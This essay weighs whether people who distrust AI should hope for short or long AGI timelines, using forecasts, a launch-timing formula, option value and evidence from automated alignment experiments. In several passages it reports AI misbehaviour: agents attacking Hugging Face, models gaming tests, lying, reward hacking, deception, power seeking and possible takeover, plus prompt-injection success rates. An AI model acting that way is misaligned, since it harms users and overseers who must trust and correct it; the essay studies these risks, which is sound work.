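# Should one hope for a long or a short AGI timeline if one does not trust AI to share one's values?

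## What does it mean to hope for a long or a short timeline?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Hoping for a short or a long timeline means hoping that AGI comes soon or late, and someone who does not trust it to share their values has reasons for either hope. If AGI came late, researchers would have more time to make it trustworthy. But people are dying now of diseases that AGI might help to cure, a nuclear war or a pandemic could strike while everyone waits, and a later start could leave less time at the stage when preparation works best. People on both sides of the debate use some terms in more than one sense, so it helps to define them before weighing these reasons.

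A *timeline* is the time from now until AGI exists, though many writers measure to a different endpoint. The commentator Zvi lists several in *Quickly, There's No Time*: the first AI with some particular ability, an effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events, the point when AIs are visibly in charge, and the death of everyone. These may be years apart, so two people who both name 2030 can still disagree widely about what will have happened by then.

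*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. It can be slow or fast, smooth or sudden. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, illustrates the difference in speed. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technology would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI that does AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, and then takes only months, weeks or days to produce technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI also speeds up its own improvement, but this requires automating the physical side of making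 AI too, so the change takes years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think AI would only make research modestly faster or keep it from stagnating. She thinks this disagreement about takeoff now divides worried people from unworried ones more than disagreement about the date of AGI does.

*Alignment* means making an AI pursue what the people it serves intend. A *misaligned* AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended, and an *AI takeover* happens when misaligned AI gains lasting control of the future against human wishes. An AI that faithfully served the head of one company would be aligned, but it might share few of the values of a person living under its influence. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 policy scenario from the AI Futures Project by Thomas Larsen and co-writers, raises this worry, arguing that if companies did align their AIs, a tiny group or even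 one person could control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months.

*State risk*, such as the risk of nuclear war or a pandemic, builds up with each year that humanity stays in its present condition, which is a reason to hope for a short timeline. If the yearly chance of such a disaster were one in a thousand, a figure chosen only for illustration, the risk over twenty years would be about 2 per cent. *Transition risk* is the one-off risk of catastrophe from launching AGI or superintelligence. It doesn't build up over time, and it is a reason to hope for a long timeline only if people use the extra years to make the launch safer.

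### Forecast, hope and plan

A forecast is a belief about when AGI will come, a hope is a judgement about when it would be best for it to come, and a plan is a choice about what to do. One person's forecast, hope and plan need not match. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI progress. He wrote in November 2026 that, "unfortunately," the intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI improves AI) seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. His forecast is 2027, but "unfortunately" shows that he hopes it will not come so soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), he and his co-writers set out a plan, calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

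The same group has added to a common confusion between predictions and recommendations by publishing two scenarios with years in their titles. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that their goal in *AI 2027* was "predictive accuracy" and that nobody should read the scenario as a recommendation. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates, by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. Fifteen months afterwards, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) described *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, *not* a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the earlier scenario, called the new one "a wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

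The blogger Twyman, in *The Good News*, still took it for a forecast. He subtracted one title from the other, got a change of thirteen years, and concluded: "Now, the forecast has changed." He had hoped to see a cure for cancer and the reversal of ageing by 2030 and resigned himself to getting them in his seventies and eighties, but he took comfort in the apparently slower pace of AI. The group, however, wanted a delay because it did not expect one, and its actual forecasts were moving earlier that year. In April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had brought forward his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

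His mistake is understandable, because the AI Futures Project recommends the agreement between governments and predicts what would follow from it in the same document. Forecasts also depend on plans. The dates that Kokotajlo and his co-writers gave in November hold only if nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

A person can hope for a timeline without expecting it or being able to influence it. A retired teacher with no influence over any AI laboratory can consistently hope that AGI arrives in 2050 while expecting it in 2028. What she should do, including which date to prepare for, is a separate question.

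### A hard problem or a held-back technology

AGI could come late because the technology proves hard to build or because people hold it back. Someone who hopes for a long timeline could be hoping for either, and the difference matters if they distrust AI.

If AGI comes late because the technology is hard, the obstacles that delay it may also slow what comes after it. Researchers may lack some essential idea, or progress may slow once investors stop adding money and computing power at the present rate. Cotra writes in a footnote to her Planned Obsolescence post that slower takeoff probably goes together with a longer wait for fully automated science, and leaves more room for AI to speed up research before that milestone. For example, if better AI requires new chip factories and robots as well as better software, each round of improvement has to wait for them to be built, both before and after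 AGI. But the link is only a tendency. If a single missing idea were the whole obstacle, AGI might arrive late and still take off fast, because everything else would be ready.

A timeline can also be long because people hold the technology back. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, one year before AI companies would have automated their research. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. People can reverse this kind of delay, unlike one caused by an unsolved scientific problem, because a company or government can cheat on the agreement or leave it. Holding AI back may also leave an *overhang*, meaning unused computing power or methods that could make AI advance suddenly once someone used them. However, people who have chosen to wait know what they are waiting for and can use the time to work on it,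 whereas people stuck on a hard problem may not notice that they have extra years.

A single forecast date usually combines two possible causes of delay. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2050 may think the science will take that long, or may expect laws, wars and public opposition to delay it. The distinction matters when deciding what to hope for, because people can choose restraint but can't change how hard the science is.

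### What kind of distrust?

"I do not trust AI to share my values" can mean that the speaker believes AI's values will differ, does not know whether they will, or has no way to check.

The AI Futures Project comes close to believing that AI's values will differ from ours, at least if companies keep racing one another. In *AI 2040* the group writes that it does not expect humans to keep effective control as AIs become superintelligent, and in November Lifland and colleagues added that companies are not on track to align an AI able to take over their research. Some evidence supports this view. Frontier models, as Mother Jones notes, have tended to put scoring well on tests above their designers' wishes, most visibly in 2026 when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Present training can evidently produce aims that nobody intended. Extending this conclusion to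 much more capable systems, trained by methods that researchers have yet to invent, is an inference.

Not knowing whether AI will share one's values is different from expecting that it won't, and is perhaps more common. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that nobody has a validated method for estimating the chance that AI will destroy humanity. It compares such estimates to an announcement that there is an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, which readers would want evidence for before taking the number seriously. It addresses extinction risk, but estimates of whether AI will share human values rest on no firmer method. Somebody who accepts this argument has no reason to feel reassured, since a low estimate without support is no better than a high one. They can still try a low guess and a high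 one, and see whether their preference between early and late AGI changes.

Another person may be unable to check whether an AI shares their values, even if it shares them completely. Part of the obstacle is technical, because good behaviour in a test does not establish what a system will do outside it. Another part is access. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. When METR published the results on 5 November 2026, Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Mother Jones adds that companies still decide whether to let outside evaluators in. METR was studying the speed of research, not the models' values, but an outsider who wanted to examine those values would have to ask the same companies for access.

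If somebody invented a reliable test of an AI's values tomorrow, it would help people differently depending on why they distrust AI. Those who distrust it because they cannot check its values could now check them. Those who do not know whether it shares their values would learn the answer and could then decide. But those who believe that its values will differ from theirs would expect it to fail the test, and would still want time for researchers to fix it. Extra years are therefore worth different things to these people. If researchers improve alignment but nobody opens the laboratories to inspection, the extra years do little for people who distrust AI because they must take a company's word.

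### How soon is soon?

Present forecasts run from next year to the second half of the century. At the early end, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines in August, and by 10 November the group had shortened them a great deal. All the group's forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Zvi thinks the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50 per cent. The late end comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey conducted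 in April and May. The median expert on its panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave 2047.

Part of this gap comes from the questions. The institute set a demanding standard for AGI. It required a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Its dates also apply only if AGI comes this century. A rough combination of the medians puts the typical expert's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40 per cent (80 per cent times one half).

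The rest is a disagreement about evidence. Lifland and his colleagues changed their minds mainly because METR found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. They took this to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even under the most aggressive of their earlier models, the chance of that by that date was less than 4 per cent. But outsiders cannot examine the data that Anthropic redacted, and OpenAI, which published richer data in the same month, found only a small increase on a similar measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures on actual use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

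There is also reason to doubt the late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, though AI experts had underestimated it too. In the institute's own survey, for example, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Such short-term errors do not prove that 2050 is wrong, but they are a reason not to rely on that date. The November forecasts, meanwhile, rely heavily on one report. A reader therefore has grounds to treat AGI before 2030 as a serious possibility, but not as settled.

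What counts as a "short" or "long" timeline depends on this range, which changes over time. A decade ago, as Cotra recalls, people argued over whether AGI was more than a century away or might come in as little as twenty years. Today even people who doubt the dangers often expect it within ten. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, at a conference that autumn: "Long timelines aren't what they used to be." The AI Futures Project sees superintelligence in 2040 as a decade's reprieve that governments would have to fight for, whereas the median expert on the institute's panel thinks it unlikely that even AGI will exist by then.

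## When is waiting worth it?

For someone who cares about the long-run future, a delay in itself matters very little. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued this in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), though the paper at first seems to make the case for hurrying. It assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about ten trillion stars, and that ten billion people could live around each of them. On those figures, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the stars. If those lives would be worth living, settling the stars one second sooner looks better than almost anything else a person could do.

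But galaxies last for billions of years, and people can realistically move the date by only years or decades. A delay therefore loses a tiny fraction of the future, whereas a catastrophe that wipes out humanity or permanently cripples it loses nearly everything. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The figure is easy to reproduce, since one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years. (Many writers now use "astronomical waste" for the cost of failure, as the reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out, but Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

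This argument takes the impersonal view, which counts everyone who might exist later as well as people alive now. On the person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now, speed matters much more, because those people may die before the benefits arrive. The argument also assumes that the future will be long. *Summary*, an outline of the paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, objects that preventing a catastrophe is overwhelmingly valuable only if humanity can then eliminate most later risks. If civilisation had only another thousand years, one percentage point of safety would be worth ten years of delay, not ten million. Still, people who hope for trustworthy AGI have some reason to assume a long future, since they expect such an AI to help remove the later risks.

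### Weighing two risks

Someone who puts safety before speed need not favour delay, because a civilisation that waits for AGI may destroy itself in some other way first. Binder published a simple model of this problem in 2021. People can launch a superintelligence whenever they like, and humanity achieves its full potential if the superintelligence is aligned and goes extinct if it isn't. Until the launch, humanity also faces some chance of extinction from other causes. The best launch date is the one that maximises the chance of the good outcome. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes the model as weighing state risk, which accumulates during the wait, against transition risk, which humanity faces once, at launch.

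A slightly more general formula leaves room for outcomes between the best and the worst:

V(T) = S(T) × [(1 − p(T)) × A + p(T) × U]

- T is the date of the launch, and V(T) is the expected value of launching then.
- S(T) is the chance that nothing else has ruined civilisation by that date.
- p(T) is the chance that an AI launched at that date takes control with values other than one's own.
- A is the value of the future if AI shares one's values, and U is its value if AI does not.

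The best date is easier to find if we set A to 1 and U to 0, so that a takeover loses everything. *The standard case for delaying AI* disputes setting U to 0, because AIs might build a civilisation with some value. With these values the formula becomes V(T) = S(T) × (1 − p(T)), the chance that civilisation survives until the launch and the launch then goes well.

Delaying the launch by a year lowers the chance of surviving until the launch by the yearly state risk, h, and raises the chance that the launch goes well, 1 − p, by however much p falls that year. Their product grows only if the chance of a good launch rises by a larger proportion than the chance of survival falls.

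In calculus, with a prime for the yearly rate of change, S′ = −hS. It follows that V′ = S × [−p′ − h(1 − p)], which is positive exactly when

−p′ / (1 − p) > h

Waiting is worth it as long as the yearly fall in p, divided by 1 − p, is greater than the yearly state risk. Binder's model has the same condition. Bostrom writes that the best time to stop waiting in that model is when "the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard". Safety here is the chance that the AI is aligned, 1 − p, so its proportional rate of improvement is the yearly fall in p divided by 1 − p.

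"Proportional" here refers to the chance of success, not the remaining danger. If researchers reduce p from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, they halve the danger but raise the chance of success only from 98 to 99 per cent. That gain justifies roughly one more year of waiting if the state risk is 1 per cent a year, and about five years if it is 0.2 per cent.

The condition compares launching now only with launching a year later, so it can mislead when progress comes in bursts. Suppose p stays at 30 per cent for ten years and then drops to 15 per cent because researchers can then study nearly finished systems. The condition favours launching at once in each of those ten years. Yet with a state risk of 0.2 per cent a year, waiting for the drop raises the chance of a good outcome from 70 to 83 per cent. When p changes unevenly, one therefore has to compare launch dates across the whole period.

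The formula also treats the launch as a single event on a date that somebody could choose. Bostrom concedes that the change may come gradually and that nobody directly controls the date. The formula is therefore better suited to deciding which date to hope for than to deciding what to do.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 30 per cent today and falls continuously at a relative rate of 10 per cent a year, and that the state risk is 0.2 per cent a year. Published estimates of p vary widely. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's value of 75 per cent for the probability of catastrophe if AI companies go through takeoff at full speed, and notes that surveys report medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

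At the start, p falls by about 3 percentage points a year. Dividing this by the 70 per cent chance of success gives 4.3 per cent, more than twenty times the state risk, so waiting is clearly worth it. After ten years, p is down to 11 per cent and falls by 1.1 points a year. Dividing by 89 per cent gives 1.2 per cent, still six times the state risk. After about 27 years, p is 2 per cent and falls by only 0.2 points a year, which matches the state risk. From then on, another year of waiting adds more danger than it removes.

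The same answer comes from a short calculation. If p falls at a rate r, the yearly fall is r × p, and waiting stops paying when r × p / (1 − p) = h. Solving for p gives

p = h / (h + r) = 0.002 / 0.102 ≈ 2 per cent

p takes ln(0.30 / 0.0196) / 0.1, or about 27 years, to fall from 30 per cent to 1.96 per cent. Bostrom derives a similar expression for the best launch date, with the death rate of living people in place of h. His expression reduces to this one if nobody dies after a successful launch.

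Waiting the full 27 years raises the chance of a good outcome from 70 per cent to about 93 per cent. Three-quarters of that gain comes in the first ten years, when the chance reaches 87 per cent. It changes little after that, and is 92 per cent for a launch after either twenty or forty years. Someone who accepts these numbers should care a great deal whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2037, but hardly at all whether it comes in 2046 or 2066.

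Waiting stops being worthwhile at the same value of p, however much one distrusts AI at the outset. Someone who starts with p at 5 per cent and someone who starts at 75 per cent should both want to wait until it falls to about 2 per cent. If p falls at the same rate for both, the first should hope for a wait of about nine years and the second for about 36. Even mild distrust can therefore justify hoping for a longer delay than most forecasters at AI companies expect.

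A higher state risk shortens the best wait. If the state risk h were 1 per cent a year instead of 0.2, the best wait in the example would drop from 27 years to 12, and p at launch would be 9 per cent. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reports that he thought state risks were low compared with the risk from AI, and that it was therefore probably bad, on the impersonal view, for machine intelligence to come sooner.

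Governments and companies may well use such a higher figure, because they care about their own survival as well as humanity's. A government that sees a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing everything in a war would launch as soon as p fell to 9 per cent, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until 2 per cent. Safety research can then leave humanity worse off. A method that cut p from 12 to 8 per cent could lead the government to launch straight away, when everyone would otherwise have waited.

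### Distrust that time does not cure

Waiting is worth it in the example because p falls, and this matters more than where p starts. Distrust is a reason to hope for a long timeline only if the risk falls with time. Someone who puts p at 10 per cent and expects it to fall by a tenth of its value each year should hope for a wait of about sixteen years. Someone who puts p at 90 per cent and expects it never to change distrusts AI far more but gains nothing from waiting, since a launch in 2060 would be just as likely to go wrong as one in 2027, and some other disaster might come first.

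*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same principle to proposals for slowing AI down. Gan, an economist, writes that extra time "is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection", and that nobody has measured how much protection a month of research buys. He adds that a pause does not remove every danger from AI. Models already running can still act against their developers' intentions while companies hold back stronger ones, and the longer they run, the more chances they have. That danger belongs in h in the formula.

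The table keeps p at 30 per cent today and the state risk at 0.2 per cent a year, and varies only how fast p falls.

| Fall in p per year, as a share of itself | Best wait | p at launch | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 years | 0.4% | 98% |
| 10% | 27 years | 2% | 93% |
| 2% | 60 years | 9% | 81% |
| 1% | 59 years | 17% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 10 years | 29% | 70% |
| 0% | None | 30% | 70% |

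The best wait is longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. If it improves fast, the work is soon done, and if it barely improves, waiting achieves little. Bostrom found the same pattern in his 2026 model, which counts only existing people. A long best wait does not mean that waiting helps much. If safety improves at a rate of 1 per cent, people would have to wait 59 years to raise the chance of a good outcome from 70 to 74 per cent. That is a lot to ask of governments for a gain that a small error in the estimates could erase. At a rate of 50 per cent, waiting nine years raises the chance to 98 per cent.

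If p never falls, the choice is between building AGI and never building it. Let W be the value of never building it: the chance that civilisation reaches lasting safety without AGI, multiplied by how good that future would be compared with A. Never building is better when W is greater than 1 − p, so if p is fixed at 30 per cent, W has to be above 70 per cent. Somebody who gives civilisation a 90 per cent chance of lasting safety without AGI, and thinks that future would be 80 per cent as good as A, gets a W of 72 per cent and should narrowly prefer never building AGI. Somebody who puts both figures at 50 per cent gets 25 per cent, and should prefer never building it only if p is above 75 per cent.

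A high W requires people to reduce the other risks without AGI's help. If state risk stayed at 0.2 per cent a year for ever, civilisation would last 500 years on average, with about a 14 per cent chance of surviving for a thousand. On the scale of *Astronomical Waste*, 500 years is close to nothing, so even a launch with a poor chance of success would be better than never launching. Prospects without AI matter in economic models too. *The AI Dilemma*, a post that extends a model by the economist Chad Jones, shows that allowing for economic growth from sources other than AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

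If p falls, never launching is better only if W exceeds the value of launching on the best date, which is 93 per cent in the main example. Few people who think time will make AI safer are that confident in a future without it, so most of them should want AGI late rather than never. Even the best-known advocates of a ban may belong to this group. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard disaster as almost certain if anybody builds superintelligence soon, and they propose a treaty of unlimited duration. Yet Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay, perhaps with the help of people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence. They put p close to 100 per cent today but think it could fall a long way.

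This reasoning assumes that the years before the launch have no value of their own. On the impersonal view that is nearly true, because a few decades are negligible beside billions of years. But a parent who thinks AGI will probably kill everyone, whenever it comes, has a reason to want it to come after her children have grown up.

### Keeping the choice open

Another argument for waiting does not depend on p falling. If people do not build AGI this year, they can still build it next year, but if misaligned AI takes control, they cannot regain it. It can therefore be worth waiting to learn more before making a choice that may be irreversible.

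Economists developed this idea for decisions about nature. *Metis AI* (2026) credits Arrow and Fisher with showing in 1974 that, when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, it is valuable to keep the ability to act differently as new information arrives. They called this quasi-option value. *Option value, an introductory guide* defines it as the gain from learning something new while delaying an irreversible development, and illustrates it with a piece of land. The owner of a valley who leaves it wild can still build on it once she knows what it is worth, but she can't restore the valley if she builds first and regrets it.

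The formula misses this value because it assumes p is known in advance. Suppose nobody knows whether alignment is easy or hard, and the two are equally likely. If p is 5 per cent in the easy case and 55 per cent in the hard case, it averages 30 per cent, so launching now has a 70 per cent chance of going well. Suppose also that ten years of research would not lower p in either case, but would reveal which case is true.

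Whether those ten years are worth having depends on W. If W is 60 per cent, people who learn that alignment is easy will launch, with a 95 per cent chance of success, and people who learn that it is hard will refrain, since 60 per cent is better than 45. The average is 77.5 per cent, or 76 per cent after allowing for ten years of state risk, which is better than the 70 per cent from launching now. But if W is only 30 per cent, they will launch whatever they learn, so waiting only adds ten years of state risk and lowers their chance of success from 70 to 69 per cent. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even if p never falls, provided that what people learn might persuade them not to build.

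In practice, research both reduces the danger and reveals how large it is. Bostrom models this by supposing that the initial risk could be anything from 1 to 99 per cent, and that researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. A system fails the test with a probability equal to its risk, so very dangerous systems fail repeatedly, but a system with a 10 per cent risk is hard to tell from one with a 20 per cent risk. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, instead of setting a fixed date. He warns that the tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

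The argument from irreversibility fails if waiting teaches people nothing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about when companies should adopt AI, distinguishes simply waiting from running a small trial. A company that simply waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own offices, whereas a company that runs a trial does learn this. Delaying AGI by a decade would likewise keep options open but teach people nothing about alignment if nobody studied it. Irreversibility also can't be a reason to put off every large change, or people in 1800 should have put off the industrial revolution. If AGI is different, it is because a mistake could be permanent for everyone and because researchers already know some of what they need to find out.

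The case for waiting also fails if people can't revisit the decision later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites earlier strategy research which found that waiting counts as holding an option only if one has a credible right to act later. A temporary halt to AI could become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its oldest nuclear plants, and it eventually abandoned nuclear power altogether. Bostrom describes how this could happen with AGI even if everyone involved acted sensibly. The people deciding when to launch may always be neither very old nor very ill, and may gain from waiting a few more decades. By then, a new group in the same position would be in charge and would have its own reasons to wait.

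During a delay, people may also lose the chance to build AGI safely while remaining able to build it. A careful company that holds back does not preserve that chance if a careless rival goes ahead. If computing power keeps getting cheaper during a halt, dangerous AI might eventually run on ordinary consumer hardware, where no government could control it. In either case p, the chance of losing control, rises with time, and waiting does harm even if there is no state risk. Suppose a ten-year delay meant that AGI was launched by a developer with a 50 per cent chance of losing control instead of one with a 30 per cent chance. With the state risk included, the chance of a good outcome would fall from 70 per cent to 49 per cent.

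## How much does extra time reduce the risk that AI has other values?

The main example in the last section assumed that p, the chance that an AI takes control with values other than one's own, falls by a tenth of its value each year. That decline would require somebody to work out how to give an AI the intended goals and how to check that it has them. This work could progress as more people join it, slow ideas mature, researchers experiment on stronger models, and AI does some of the research itself, but only some of these changes take years.

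### What turns years into alignment

Adding researchers mainly takes money. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of people holds alignment back, and that they have far too few researchers to pursue all their promising directions. Where the work divides easily, a thousand people can do in five years what five hundred would do in ten, so a bigger budget does as much good as a later AGI. Newcomers need only a few years to learn the field.

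Other work can't be sped up by adding people. Suppose researchers first need a theory of how a neural network comes to have goals, then a way to detect those goals, and then a test that a government could rely on. If each step takes five years, they could finish all three before AGI in 2045, but only the theory before AGI in 2031. This kind of progress depends most on calendar years and least on money. Even so, *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that slow research is worth starting when AGI seems near, because AI-assisted researchers could take it over later. That helps only if the AI is capable and honest enough to help finish it.

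Some experiments require more capable AI than exists today. For example, nobody can study how a model behaves during weeks of independent work until a model can work for that long. A fault too minor to notice in a weak model may also become dangerous in its successor. Researchers would therefore learn a great deal about today's models from ten more years of studying them, but perhaps much less about later models.

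Automating alignment research also requires capable models and the computing power to run them, and it might compress years of research into weeks. Models already help build their successors, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether they can help alignment researchers in the same way. Bostrom's 2026 model assumes a burst of safety progress once AGI exists. But if AI speeds up capabilities work much more than alignment work, p could rise as AI improves.

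### Does slowing AI slow alignment too?

The main argument against expecting much from a general slowdown is that alignment research advances by studying and using frontier models. On this view, delaying those models also delays alignment research, so the extra years help little.

A small extension of the formula shows how far this argument goes. Suppose p falls for two reasons. Work that needs only time lowers it at a rate a per year. Each unit of progress in AI capability lowers it further, at a rate b, because researchers can study and use better models. If AGI is T years and D units of capability away, and p₀ is the value of p today, then at launch

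ln p = ln p₀ − aT − bD

Slowing AI down lengthens the time T but doesn't change D, the distance developers have to cover. Alignment research makes less progress per year but has more years to make it.

Suppose p₀ is 30 per cent and better models will halve it by the time AGI arrives. If a is zero, p at launch is 15 per cent whether AGI takes five years or ten, so a slowdown only adds five years of state risk, or about one percentage point at 0.2 per cent a year. If a is 5 per cent, the slowdown lowers p at launch from about 12 to 9 per cent. If better models contribute nothing and a is 10 per cent, it lowers p at launch from 18 to 11 per cent. The more the reduction in p depends on frontier models, the less a slowdown helps, but even complete dependence would make it only slightly harmful.

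During a complete halt, by contrast, capability stops advancing, so p can fall only through work that needs nothing but time. If the halt leaves an overhang, developers might reach AGI very quickly once it ends, and researchers would have less time to learn from each new model. That would make b smaller, and p at launch could end up higher than without the halt.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, nevertheless favours a halt. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team proposed that countries ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The team wants to stop before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, and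 thinks the halt might have to last decades. It considers alignment research "too nascent, and the problem too difficult". Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can set those numbers by hand to give it a chosen goal, or say with certainty why it made a particular choice.

In response to the argument from frontier models, they write that the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, nobody can safely run the most instructive experiments. They also don't count on early AGI to do the alignment research, because an AGI that could automate research might also set off rapid and uncontrollable gains in capability.

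They also have to explain why, if the field has achieved little so far, the next twenty years would go better, especially without stronger models to study. One possible answer is that a ban on building stronger AI would free many talented people and a lot of money for alignment. Predicting whether those people would succeed means guessing the value of a, and the proposal gives no figure for it.

Scher and colleagues support their pessimism by pointing to easier problems that developers had failed to solve. Users could still craft prompts that made models break their developers' rules, and models still lied and exploited loopholes in their tasks. Some of this evidence has since weakened, though progress has been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers a related weakness called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document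 that the model reads. On an outside benchmark, an attacker's chance of succeeding within fifteen attempts was 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8 and 2 per cent against Opus 5. It was 20 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, barely lower than the 20.8 per cent against its predecessor. A stronger attacker, given 200 attempts at each of forty coding tasks, succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in thirteen of them.

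### An experiment with automated researchers

The most direct evidence on whether AI can do alignment research comes from an August experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known faults and aimed to train each one out of a small open model with roughly two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The faults included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

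For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. It then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score, and shared the result with the other copies before trying again. A second AI checked the code and rejected any method that used the test questions or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

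The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that went from 40 to 70 per cent on a benchmark, for example, had closed half the gap. For each fault, the researchers took the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. They also threw out methods that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

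The automated researchers improved the scores for all ten faults. For each fault, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the AI had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly persisted when another AI probed the models in open-ended conversations.

For comparison, 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans closed 20 per cent. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers were paid $150. Giving the AI a human idea to start from made no difference to the results.

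The comparison favors the AI, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted plans and never saw how they performed, while the AI could revise its methods repeatedly. The AI's result for each fault was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which suggests that the humans struggled partly because they couldn't adjust their plans. The experiment is stronger evidence that AI can search efficiently through many known kinds of method than that it has better ideas than people.

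In a second test, closer to what developers would need, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 correct all ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. A weaker model can apparently do much of the routine work of aligning a slightly stronger one. But Opus 4.8 scored only two points higher than Sonnet 5 on a general index of capability (158 against 156), and superintelligence would be much further ahead of whatever was aligning it.

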